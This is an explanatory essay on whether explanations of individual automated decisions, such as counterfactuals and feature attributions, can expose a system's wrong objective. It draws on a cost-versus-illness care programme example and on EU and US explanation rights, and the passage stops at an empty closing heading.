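# Whether explanations of single decisions can reveal that an AI system's objective is wrong

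## How a decision can be explained correctly while the objective behind it is wrong

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use statistical models to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a loan, a treatment, a job or a benefit. The model typically turns a person's records into a score, and the organisation acts on it. Someone who loses out can often demand a *decision-level explanation*, an account of why one person received one decision. Many lawyers and computer scientists hope that such explanations will also help people discover a less visible fault, in which a system does exactly what its builders intended but they gave it the wrong objective.

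Suppose a patient with a long-term illness applies to a programme of extra nursing care meant for the sickest patients and is turned down. The staff correctly explain that the software scored her 41, below the 55 needed for admission, mainly because she had few hospital visits, few prescriptions and no specialist referrals in the past year. She can check these facts against her own records, but she still can't tell what the score measures. It forecasts how much her care will cost next year. The explanation doesn't reveal this because few visits and prescriptions would also lower a sensible forecast of illness. If she has seen few doctors because the clinic is two bus rides away, the programme will mistake her low forecast cost for a sign that she is healthy.

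The patient is made up, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm that predicted cost in the same way.

The *purpose* of a decision is what it should serve, which here is giving extra care to the sickest patients. The *objective* is what the builders made the system predict or maximise, which here is next year's spending. Spending is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. An objective that departs from the purpose is *misspecified*, and a system can meet it perfectly and still decide wrongly.

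### From purpose to decision

Several choices lie between the purpose and the refusal, and people make most of them before the patient's record enters the system.

The problem can start with a system's purpose, because the people involved may not agree on it. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, list three things a lender might want from credit scoring: few defaults, high profit, or a way to reach applicants whom other lenders overlook. A lender that wants profit would have its model predict the expected profit on each applicant, while one that wants few defaults would have it predict the chance of default. In a starker case, Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how some American universities use financial aid to attract students, predicting the discount that will persuade each applicant to enroll. In one illustration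 they quote, a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered a poor student's tuition, splits it among four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere, and collects an extra $240,000 over four years. Whether that objective is misspecified depends on whether one thinks financial aid is for students who need it or for the university's budget.

Once a purpose is settled, the builders have to turn it into something a computer can predict. An employer may want "good" sales staff, perhaps meaning personable ones, but have only sales figures to measure them by, so a good employee becomes one with high predicted sales. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that people negotiate these choices as they go and rarely think explicitly about values. If a purpose has several parts and the builders pick only one, the system may look excellent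 on that part and do badly on the whole. Coston and colleagues (2022) call this omitted payoff bias in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *Y\**, the outcome people care about but cannot observe directly, from *Y*, the recorded proxy that the model predicts instead. Its pairs include medical need and the cost of care, creditworthiness and loan default, reoffending and re-arrest, and job performance and supervisors' reviews. The gap between *Y\** and *Y* can differ between groups. Police arrest some groups more than others for the same conduct, so a model of re-arrest overstates how often those groups reoffend.

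(Writers on discrimination often use "proxy" differently, for an input that gives away a protected trait, as a postcode may give away race. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) defines the word in that sense. One system can have both kinds, with a postcode standing in for race among its inputs and cost standing in for illness as its target.)

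The training labels are the values of the proxy in past cases, and they can mislead even when the proxy is reasonable. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lent to them. Earlier decisions also change the outcomes in the records. Selbst and Barocas describe a pneumonia risk model, examined by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The association was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing and came to hospital sooner, and the hospital regarded them as high-risk and treated them faster and with more attention. The labels recorded how patients fared with that treatment, but a doctor deciding whom to treat first needs to know how they would fare without it.

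A computer then fits a model to the labels by searching for a rule that forecasts the proxy well from the records. The rule may forecast badly, or worse for some groups than for others. It also lacks much of the information a person would consider, such as a test result that arrived this morning or something a social worker heard on the phone.

The last step is deciding how to act on the forecast. In an illustration by Selbst and Barocas, one lender automatically rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50 percent, while a credit union with a community mission sends everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. Both could be using the same model. The purpose can also change at this stage. Chicago's police used a list of the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in a year. The city sought funding for the list as a way to bring those people social services,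 but in the end only put them under surveillance.

### Four faults behind one refusal

Suppose the patient is right that she belongs in the nursing programme. At least four different faults could have kept her out.

Her personal data might be wrong. For example, the hospital may have filed one of her stays under another patient's name. Someone could find this error by checking her own records, without knowing how the software works.

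The *model* might be inaccurate. Suppose her record is correct and the software forecasts $3,000 of spending, but patients with records like hers regularly cost $12,000. One patient's bill proves little, since any forecast is sometimes wrong. Someone would have to compare many forecasts with what the health system later spent.

The *threshold* might be in the wrong place. The forecasts are good, but a cut-off of 55 leaves a third of the programme's places empty, and she would have got in at 40. Evidence of a misplaced threshold comes from the programme's capacity and from how people just below the cut-off do without the extra care.

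Or the *objective* might be misspecified. In this case, the applicant's record is correct, the forecast of her spending is accurate to the dollar, and the cut-off fills every place. But she is still one of the sickest applicants, and her care costs little because she gets so little of it. To show this, someone must measure illness independently of spending and establish what the programme is for.

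The usual tests of a model do not catch this last fault. Developers hold back some of the past cases, have the model forecast them, and count how often it is right. But the held-back cases carry the same kind of label as the training cases, so if the label is spending, the test measures how well the model forecasts spending. When the labels are wrong in the same way in both sets, Passi and Barocas write, there is "simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes". That holds if developers use only those data. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends checking whether the chosen target also predicts other outcomes it should be related to. For instance, if spending tracks illness well, it should predict later emergencies about equally well for rich and poor patients.

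The remedies differ, as does the evidence. Correcting a hospital record helps one patient, but changing the objective could reorder the whole list, so that some people who now get extra care would lose it. This gives the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) more reason to resist changing the objective.

### What an explanation can contain

*Principal reasons* are a short list of the factors that counted most against someone. American lenders have long sent such lists to rejected applicants, usually with no more than four entries. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. One accepted way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed and report the factors on which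 the applicant falls furthest behind them. The patient's "few hospital visits" is a principal reason.

A *feature attribution* assigns a number to each input, such as minus nine points for the few visits and minus four for the few prescriptions. A common way to get these numbers is to vary the inputs around one case, record how the score changes, and fit a simple formula to the results. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) stresses that such a formula is reliable only near that case. The numbers also depend on the chosen comparison. Measuring how much a person's salary contributed to a refusal, for example, means asking what would have happened with a different salary, and it is unclear which salary to use.

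A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. The applicant can use this without knowing how the model works inside. Several such statements are usually true of the same decision. For example, a longer employment history might also have got the applicant the loan. Counterfactuals suit *recourse*, which means changing one's own situation to get a better decision under the existing rule. Wachter and colleagues also intend them for *contestation*, which means challenging the decision, or the rule behind it, as wrong.

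Barocas and colleagues observe that a counterfactual explanation tends to pick out a requirement the applicant narrowly missed and could fix, and may leave out a factor that weighed far more heavily. Counterfactuals and principal reasons both highlight a few inputs and leave out the rest.

A *description of the whole model* covers every case at once. Some models are simple enough to print in full, for example as a table of points. For others, engineers build a simpler model that gives roughly the same answers, balancing its simplicity against its accuracy and the range of cases it covers. Even a complete table of points for the nursing programme may not contain the word "cost". The table shows how the model turns records into a number, but only the people who chose the training labels can say for certain what that number predicts.

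A *justification* is an argument that the objective and the rule are good ones. Selbst and Barocas say it has to answer the question "Why are these the rules?" They expect to find the answer in development records that show which targets the builders considered, which they rejected, and what limits of money or data they worked under. For the nursing programme, the crucial record might be a memo proposing spending as the target because the billing records were complete and the medical ones were patchy. Ordinary speech and some of the literature do not distinguish justification from description. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) first equates an explanation with the "reasons or justifications" for an outcome, then settles on a narrower definition, a description of how a decision-maker got from certain inputs to a certain conclusion. Such a description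 can be entirely correct even when no good justification exists.

### Two views of what explanations do

One view is that explanations reveal the basis of a decision so that people can challenge it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that exposing the logic behind a decision can help prevent errors and settle disputes over whether a decision-maker used some criterion properly. They want an explanation to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a given factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Some answers are alarming even to non-experts. Nobody needs a theory of surgery to object if a surgeon put off an operation because of the phase of the moon. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, claims more modestly that people may disagree about whether a model's reasons are acceptable,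 but they can't debate those reasons without knowing what they are. The favourite example for this view is the pneumonia model. Once the researchers could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, they knew enough medicine to recognise that something was wrong.

The opposing view is that explanations take the objective as given and make the decision look reasonable. Selbst and Barocas think explanation is necessary but insufficient, and they criticize explanations that advise people how to do better next time. They argue that such explanations teach people the system's rules so that they can get better results under them, and shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. They also point out that when Wachter and colleagues illustrate how a counterfactual helps someone contest a decision, the person challenges it because data is inaccurate or missing. An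 applicant who is told that a low income led to the rejection may be able to prove that the lender has the wrong figure, which is useful but doesn't challenge the lender's objective.

Mittelstadt and colleagues, the same three researchers writing two years later, warn that explanations fitted to a single case are no evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable. They also warn that an organisation could offer a seemingly rational basis for an unjustifiable decision to discourage people from contesting it. Barocas and colleagues add that the deployer usually chooses which factors to disclose, and may do so in its own interests.

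Much of this disagreement is about who reads the explanation and what they already know. Both sides can accept that the patient's few hospital visits lowered her score. A doctor who knows that poor patients often go without care might ask why going without care should be taken as a sign of needing less of it. Many other readers would probably find the explanation sensible, because people who seldom go to hospital are usually well.

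## Obtaining an explanation and what the law requires it to contain

The explanation a refused person can demand depends mostly on where she lives and what she applied for. European data protection law covers loans, jobs, benefits and medical care, but its right to an explanation applies only when a machine made the decision more or less alone. American federal law entitles credit applicants to reasons for a refusal, but a patient turned away from a nursing programme couldn't use it. Neither right clearly entitles anyone to learn the AI system's objective, although European law leaves room to argue for it.

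### The dispute over a right to explanation in the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to such decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

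Neither provision contains the word "explanation". The word appears in recital 71, a passage in the preamble listing an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties by themselves, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. Selbst and Barocas cite both sides. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2017 of the regulation's "right to explanation". The same year, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed. They thought Article 15 entitled people to a general account of how a system works, but not to the reasons for one decision.

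A third approach bases the content of an explanation on its purpose. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see the factors. By the same reasoning, someone with a right to challenge the objective would need to see it. But the GDPR grants a right to contest "the decision", and it is unclear whether that right covers the choice of what the system predicts.

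### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main point of the dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet, which found her not creditworthy enough.

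CK went to the Austrian data protection authority to find out why she couldn't have a cheap phone contract, and the authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its calculation. The company appealed, claiming trade secrets. It had told her only that the calculation gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which a federal court found insufficient in October 2019. The company disclosed nothing more and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK had to sue again after years of seeking an explanation.

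The Viennese court that heard the new case appointed an expert, who wanted the company to hand over four things: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To check the answers, the expert also asked for a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. A check was warranted because the information the company had sent CK showed that she had very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite.

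The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) contains a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, concisely and in plain language, even if the system is complicated. Neither a formula nor a detailed list of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't understand them. If the Viennese court confirmed that there were two conflicting results, the company would have to explain the difference.

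For credit profiles like CK's, the Court suggested that the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and Mittelstadt helped to devise. Such explanations may therefore satisfy the right to an explanation, although the two had argued that no such right existed.

An organisation can no longer flatly refuse an explanation by citing trade secrets. If it thinks an answer would reveal its secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the applicant may see. The Court found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it excluded access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business secret. The authority or court may still decide that CK should not see the formula.

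Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, says the judgment leaves unclear which authority should weigh the secrets of a global business, and whether that authority would have the technical skill to understand them. It adds that explanations may be only approximate for models that even their developers struggle to understand. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), nevertheless wrote to the trade body for financial service providers within two weeks of the judgment to alert its members to the right as it applies to credit scoring.

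In an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court held that calculating a score already counts as an automated decision under the GDPR if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it. A scoring company like Dun & Bradstreet is therefore unlikely to escape the rules on automated decisions just because it did not itself refuse the contract. A hospital has a better defence if a nurse actually reconsiders each patient, because the decision then no longer rests solely on automated processing.

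### Whether the "logic involved" includes the objective

In its account of the facts, the Court of Justice describes CK's score as a forecast of her "future behaviour" but never specifies which behaviour. It could have been failing to pay, paying late or cancelling the contract early. Everyone involved was trying to learn how her data became a score, and apparently nobody thought to ask what the score predicted. The answer is not among the expert's four items or the seven in the Viennese court's question to the Court of Justice, which include her data, the parameters, their origin and their influence on the rating.

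An applicant could still argue that the right includes being told what quantity the system predicts. The Court reads Article 15(1)(h) as covering "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles, and it cites official guidelines under which organisations should explain the rationale or the criteria behind a decision. It also considers the main purpose of the right to be letting people contest decisions effectively. It is hard to see how anyone could understand the principles behind a score, or contest it, without knowing what the score estimates.

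An explanation that follows the Court's own suggestion about varying the data can fail to reveal the system's objective. Suppose the hospital tells the patient that three more specialist referrals would have raised her score from 41 to 55. This is true, she can understand it, and it is the sort of statement the Court proposed. But she still doesn't know that the software forecasts spending, and a national judge could reasonably accept the hospital's answer as complete.

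The Court's wording supports both sides. In one passage, the Court asks only that people be able to understand *which* of their data the system used. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), adds "and how they have been used", but press releases aren't legally binding.

Another part of Article 15 entitles people to know the purposes for which an organisation processes their data. The hospital could truthfully reply that it uses the patient's records to select patients for extra care, which would tell her the purpose of the decision but not the system's objective.

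The judgment does not oblige the hospital to say why the builders chose spending over some measure of illness. A data protection authority has more power than a patient. Under Article 58, it can obtain from an organisation all the information it needs for its work, so a complaint to the authority may uncover an objective that the patient's own request did not.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains a second right to an explanation, which matters most where a human made the final decision. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, published by the European Commission, gives the current wording. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, except systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must consider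 that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making and of the main elements of the decision.

If a loan officer considers a score and then refuses the loan, the decision is probably not solely automated, but it is made on the basis of the score, so Article 86 would cover it. However, Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC reads this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does. An essay published by the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the new right may therefore have limited practical effect.

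Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed large parts of the Act shortly before they were due to start. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moves the start of sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties on the companies that build and use them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponement affects systems for employment, education and credit assessment, among others. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments do not change it. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the Act's general starting date still applies to everything not specifically postponed.

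People have formally had this right since August 2026, but until December 2027 a deployer has two possible objections. The first is that Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply yet. The second is that, under Article 111 as amended, the Act generally binds the deployer of a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if someone later makes significant changes to the system's design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) It is unclear whether a court would accept either objection. The Data Protection Report lawyers note that the first case about the AI Act to reach the Court of Justice concerns a similar right to a meaningful explanation, so that case may provide an answer.

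In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the AI amendments. The GDPR changes were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 86 doesn't mention the objective, and its phrase "the main elements of the decision" is vague. BEUC, a consumer lobby, wants official guidelines to interpret the phrase broadly. It argues that the judgment in CK's case should also apply to the AI Act, since both laws require explanations to be "meaningful", and that deployers should disclose the system's purpose, the data and how they used it. It also wants deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse. Even if the Commission adopted these proposals, a bank could state that its system's purpose is "to assess creditworthiness"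 without saying whether it predicts default or profit.

Annex IV of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to record in their technical documentation what the system is designed to optimise for and the rationale for the key design choices. This is very close to the development records that Selbst and Barocas want. However, the documentation is for the authorities, and the duty to produce it has been postponed to December 2027. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain documentation required by the Act through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. A refused applicant has no such access, so she might do better to take her case to one of those bodies than to keep writing to the bank.

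### American credit notices

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires them to notify applicants of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This notice, called an adverse action notice, must either contain the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on these requirements.

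Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and they can't omit a factor that was a principal reason. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender has to name it. If the score doesn't settle the decision and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains that it isn't enough to cite internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

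The commentary requires much less on what the factors mean. A creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a listed reason can be as brief as "length of residence". The usual limit of four reasons also comes from the commentary, which says a longer list is unlikely to help. One of its examples is "age of automobile". A lender that scored this factor must disclose it even if the applicant can't see what a car has to do with creditworthiness. She learns that the car's age counted against her, but not whether the car was too old or too new, or how its age relates to repaying a loan. She also can't tell whether the score predicts repayment at all, because a lender whose model predicts profit could send the same notice.

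Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons to give. The CFPB accepts a comparison with all applicants as well as one with applicants who only just passed. The two methods can produce different lists of reasons for the same person, and either list is acceptable.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, adds a little. A lender that used a credit score must disclose it, with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries was one of them. The lender must also disclose when it relied on information from outside sources. These disclosures don't replace the reasons for the refusal, since the factors that lowered a credit score need not be the ones that sank the application. What applicants can demand may depend on how the lender got a record. The point comes up for rental histories in PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit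 Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), a report on a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can work as proxies for unfair lending. (The warning uses "proxy" in the discrimination lawyers' sense.)

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, even if their models are so complex that they struggle to identify those reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular, and a 2023 one on the misuse of sample forms, among the 67 documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau withdrew them because it generally no longer wished to issue guidance, and it did not question the content of any of them. The regulation and its commentary remain in force, so lenders using complex models still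 owe applicants accurate and specific reasons.

A later rule, which the CFPB issued on 22 April 2026, matters more for anyone who suspects a wrong objective, because it removes disparate impact from the bureau's ECOA regulation. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* gives its effective date as 21 July 2026. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. Misspecified objectives often do this kind of harm, as when a system that predicts cost disadvantages poor patients even though its builders never meant to. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that lenders remain liable if, with discriminatory intent, they use a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait. Lenders must still send notices, but an applicant who works out from them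 that the objective is hurting her group can now do less with that discovery under ECOA, and the four bare factors in a notice are poor evidence of what anyone intended.

Some states are adding their own rights. Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). These requirements should make it much easier to find an error in a personal record, but they won't tell a customer what the bank was predicting.

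### What each right yields

| Right | Who can use it | What it yields | The objective | Why the builders chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) with Article 22 | Anyone subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to her data, perhaps as a statement of how different data would have changed the result | Arguable | Not required |
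| AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone who considers herself harmed by a significant decision that drew on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Arguable, by analogy with the GDPR | Not required |
| ECOA notice | Refused credit applicants | The principal reasons, usually four at most, often without the direction | Not required | Not required |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | People refused credit on the basis of a credit score or outside information | The score, up to four or five key factors, and the use of outside sources | Not required | Not required |
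| Colorado's AI law, from January 2027 | Customers refused a loan or account | The use of AI, the data it used, and a way to correct them | Not among the duties Crosman lists | Not among the duties Crosman lists |

### A request in outline

An organisation will probably answer a general request for "the logic" with a list of factors, because that is what most organisations have ready. It helps to ask for the predicted quantity and the label in separate questions, each with a short factual answer. An American credit applicant can send the same letter, but the lender only has to answer the part of question 4 about the principal reasons.

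1. Identify the decision by its date and reference number, and name the right. In the EU it is worth citing both Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act, since the applicant may not know how far a human was involved.
2. Ask for the predicted quantity: "What does my score estimate, in what unit, and over what period?" An answer such as "your level of risk" is too vague. "The expected cost of your care over the next twelve months" would tell the patient what she needs to know.
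3. Ask for the label: "Which recorded outcome in past cases did the developers train the model to predict, and whose records did they use?" If the organisation bought the system, ask it to put the question to the supplier.
4. Ask for the factors: "Which of my data did you use, and where did you get them? Which factors counted most, and in which direction? What changes would have led to a different decision?"
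5. Ask about the threshold and the staff: "What score did I need? Did anyone review the result, and could that person have overruled it?"
6. Ask for the justification: "Why did you choose this outcome to predict, and which alternatives did you consider?" The organisation can decline to answer, but some may have a memo to hand.
7. Ask for a reason for each question left unanswered. If an organisation in the EU pleads trade secrets, ask it to submit the material to the data protection authority or a court, as the judgment in CK's case requires.

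## What a single explanation can prove about the objective

An organisation that receives these questions may well reply with a counterfactual explanation, since the Court of Justice suggested something close to one. Wachter and colleagues published a method for computing such explanations, which does not use the purpose of the decision as an input.

### What goes into a counterfactual

Training sets the model's internal weights, which turn a person's data x into a score *f*(x). To explain one decision, the computer keeps those weights fixed and looks for altered data x′ by solving

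min over x′, max over λ: λ(*f*(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score that would change the decision, such as the 55 points that the nursing programme requires. The squared term grows as the score for the altered data gets further from y′. The distance d grows as the altered data get further from the real data, adjusted for how much each feature usually varies between people. The computer keeps raising λ, the weight on the squared term, until the altered data's score is close enough to y′. The result is approximately the nearest input that receives a different decision. For the loan applicant who earned £30,000, it was the same application with an income of £45,000.

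The training labels shaped the weights but do not appear in this formula, so the search for x′ does not use them. The symbol y′ stands for a point on the model's own scale, whatever that scale measures, and not for a label. So two models that give every possible person the same score also give every person the same counterfactuals, even if their developers used different labels and had different goals.

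*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) urges researchers to be clear about whether they are explaining a model's prediction or the real quantity it predicts. A counterfactual such as "Three more referrals would have raised your score to 55" explains the prediction. It describes how the software behaves, and would be true even if referrals had nothing to do with anyone's health.

Explanations from older AI systems had the same gap. Wachter and colleagues quote an early example in which a program recommends a tax cut because the preconditions for one, high inflation and a trade deficit, are both present. The explanation left out why those are the right preconditions, which was a question for the people who wrote the rules.

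Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are practical tools for contesting decisions. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items of data about someone, and in their reading the GDPR doesn't require it to point out which ones affected the decision. An applicant given a counterfactual that mentions income knows to check the income figure first, which helps her find an error in her data but not in the system's objective.

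They also concede that large-scale statistical analysis will probably be the best way to find systematic bias, and that it is unclear whether explanations of individual decisions can help enforce fairness at all. Their doubts seem to apply to a misspecified objective too, because it can distort every score in a system.

### One formula, two objectives

Suppose a small care programme for the sickest patients admits anyone whose predicted cost for the coming year is at least 10, in thousands of dollars. Its developer fitted this formula to the records of past patients:

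predicted cost = 1.0 × chronic conditions + 0.8 × last year's spending in thousands of dollars

Patient A has 5 chronic conditions and spent $4,000 last year. Her score is 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2, and the programme refuses her.

She is 1.8 points short. Seven conditions would have given her a score of 10.2, and an extra $2,250 of spending would have added exactly 1.8 points, so the programme can truthfully tell her that either 7 conditions or spending of $6,250 would have got her admitted. A combination of 6 conditions and $5,000 would have worked too. If her letter contains only one of these explanations, the choice depends on how the distance measure compares a chronic condition with a thousand dollars.

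The statement about 7 conditions looks sensible, since a programme for sick people should favour sicker ones. The statement about spending looks odd, since it isn't clear why spending more money should get someone a nurse. A patient whose letter mentions spending might correctly suspect that the programme is really about money. If her letter mentions the 7 conditions instead, she'll probably suspect nothing, although the formula and the objective are the same.

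But her suspicion would have been just as strong if the objective had been a good one. Imagine a second programme in a town where care is free and every clinic is close by. People there get about as much care as their illness requires, so spending is a good sign of how ill they are. The developer asks doctors to rate each past patient's illness, trains a model to predict the ratings, and arrives at the same formula:

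predicted illness = 1.0 × chronic conditions + 0.8 × last year's spending in thousands of dollars

A patient in the free-care town with the same record as patient A scores 8.2 and is refused, because the cut-off there is also 10. Her letter can contain the same counterfactuals, word for word, even though only patient A's programme has the wrong objective. If the hospital sends a feature attribution instead, both patients will read that their conditions contributed 5 points and their spending 3.2. Even the complete formula would look the same if the hospital called the result a "score".

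The difference matters a great deal to patient A. If high fees in her town keep people from getting half the care they need, she is about as ill as someone in the free-care town with 5 conditions and $8,000 of spending. The programme there would score that person at 11.4 and admit them.

The same argument works for any explanation computed only from the model and the person's data, however advanced the method. The two programmes have the same model, and the two patients have the same data, so the explanations can't differ. Only information from outside the model and the data can distinguish the programmes. If both patients asked for the name of the label, patient A would get the answer "next year's cost", and the patient in the free-care town would get "doctors' ratings of illness".

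Auditors of algorithms face a version of this problem when they check how well an algorithm predicts a proxy they find acceptable. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns that an algorithm can do well on this check and still be highly predictive of something it should not predict. In the free-care town, a formula that forecasts illness well will also forecast cost well. Studying the formula cannot establish which of the two it is really predicting, because that depends on which outcome the developer chose and how the staff use the result.

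Sometimes even the name of the label doesn't reveal that the objective is wrong. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) points out that cost and severity of illness are different kinds of property, which makes the mismatch easy to see once someone states it. But a label can be the right kind of property and still mislead, as it did for the asthma patients in the pneumonia data. In such a case, a letter explaining that the score predicts "severity of illness" would still reassure most patients.

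### Why one proxy can't settle the matter

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences*, prove a similar result for feature attributions. They study recommender systems, where a company might want to know why a user likes jazz but has only indirect evidence such as purchases, ratings or a language model's summary of the user. They write the average value of a proxy for people with the data x as

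m(x) = a·q(x) + b(x)

where q(x) is the chance that such a person has the trait of interest, a is a positive scaling factor, and b(x) is everything else that affects the proxy. In a care programme, q could be the chance of serious illness, and b would include the effects of fees and distance on spending.

Zhang and colleagues use Shapley values, a common kind of feature attribution that divides a score among the inputs. Shapley values are additive, so the value for each input is the sum of a part from the trait and a part from b. Someone who sees only the total can't separate the two parts, because shifting a little from one to the other leaves the proxy unchanged.

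The two parts can even have opposite signs. Suppose an input u ranges from −1 to 1 and averages zero, and the proxy is present in a share 0.5 + 0.3u of people. For someone with u = 1, the attribution is +0.3. The trait might follow the same formula, with the proxy measuring it perfectly, or it might follow 0.5 − 0.3u, with a bias of 0.6u making up the difference. In the second case, a higher u makes the proxy more common but the trait less common. The observable data are the same in both cases, so collecting more records of the same inputs and proxy wouldn't help tell the cases apart.

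Several proxies can help if they measure the trait in different ways. Zhang and colleagues prove that if more than half of the proxies are free of bias for a given input, the median of their attributions, after adjusting for scale, is correct. If there are only two proxies and one is biased, there is no general way to tell which one. They also warn that agreement between proxies doesn't show that most of them are sound. For example, three measures of illness that all depend on people going to the doctor may agree closely and still miss the same patients.

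Patient A's odd letter is still some evidence about the objective. The two programmes in the example share a formula, but many cost models and illness models would differ, and an emphasis on spending is probably more common among cost models. Suppose a case worker thinks cost and illness are equally likely objectives before reading the letter. If 80 percent of cost models but only 40 percent of illness models would produce a letter about spending, the letter raises the probability of a cost objective from one half to two thirds. That is far from proof, but it is a good reason to ask the hospital what the programme predicts.

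### Four levels of error

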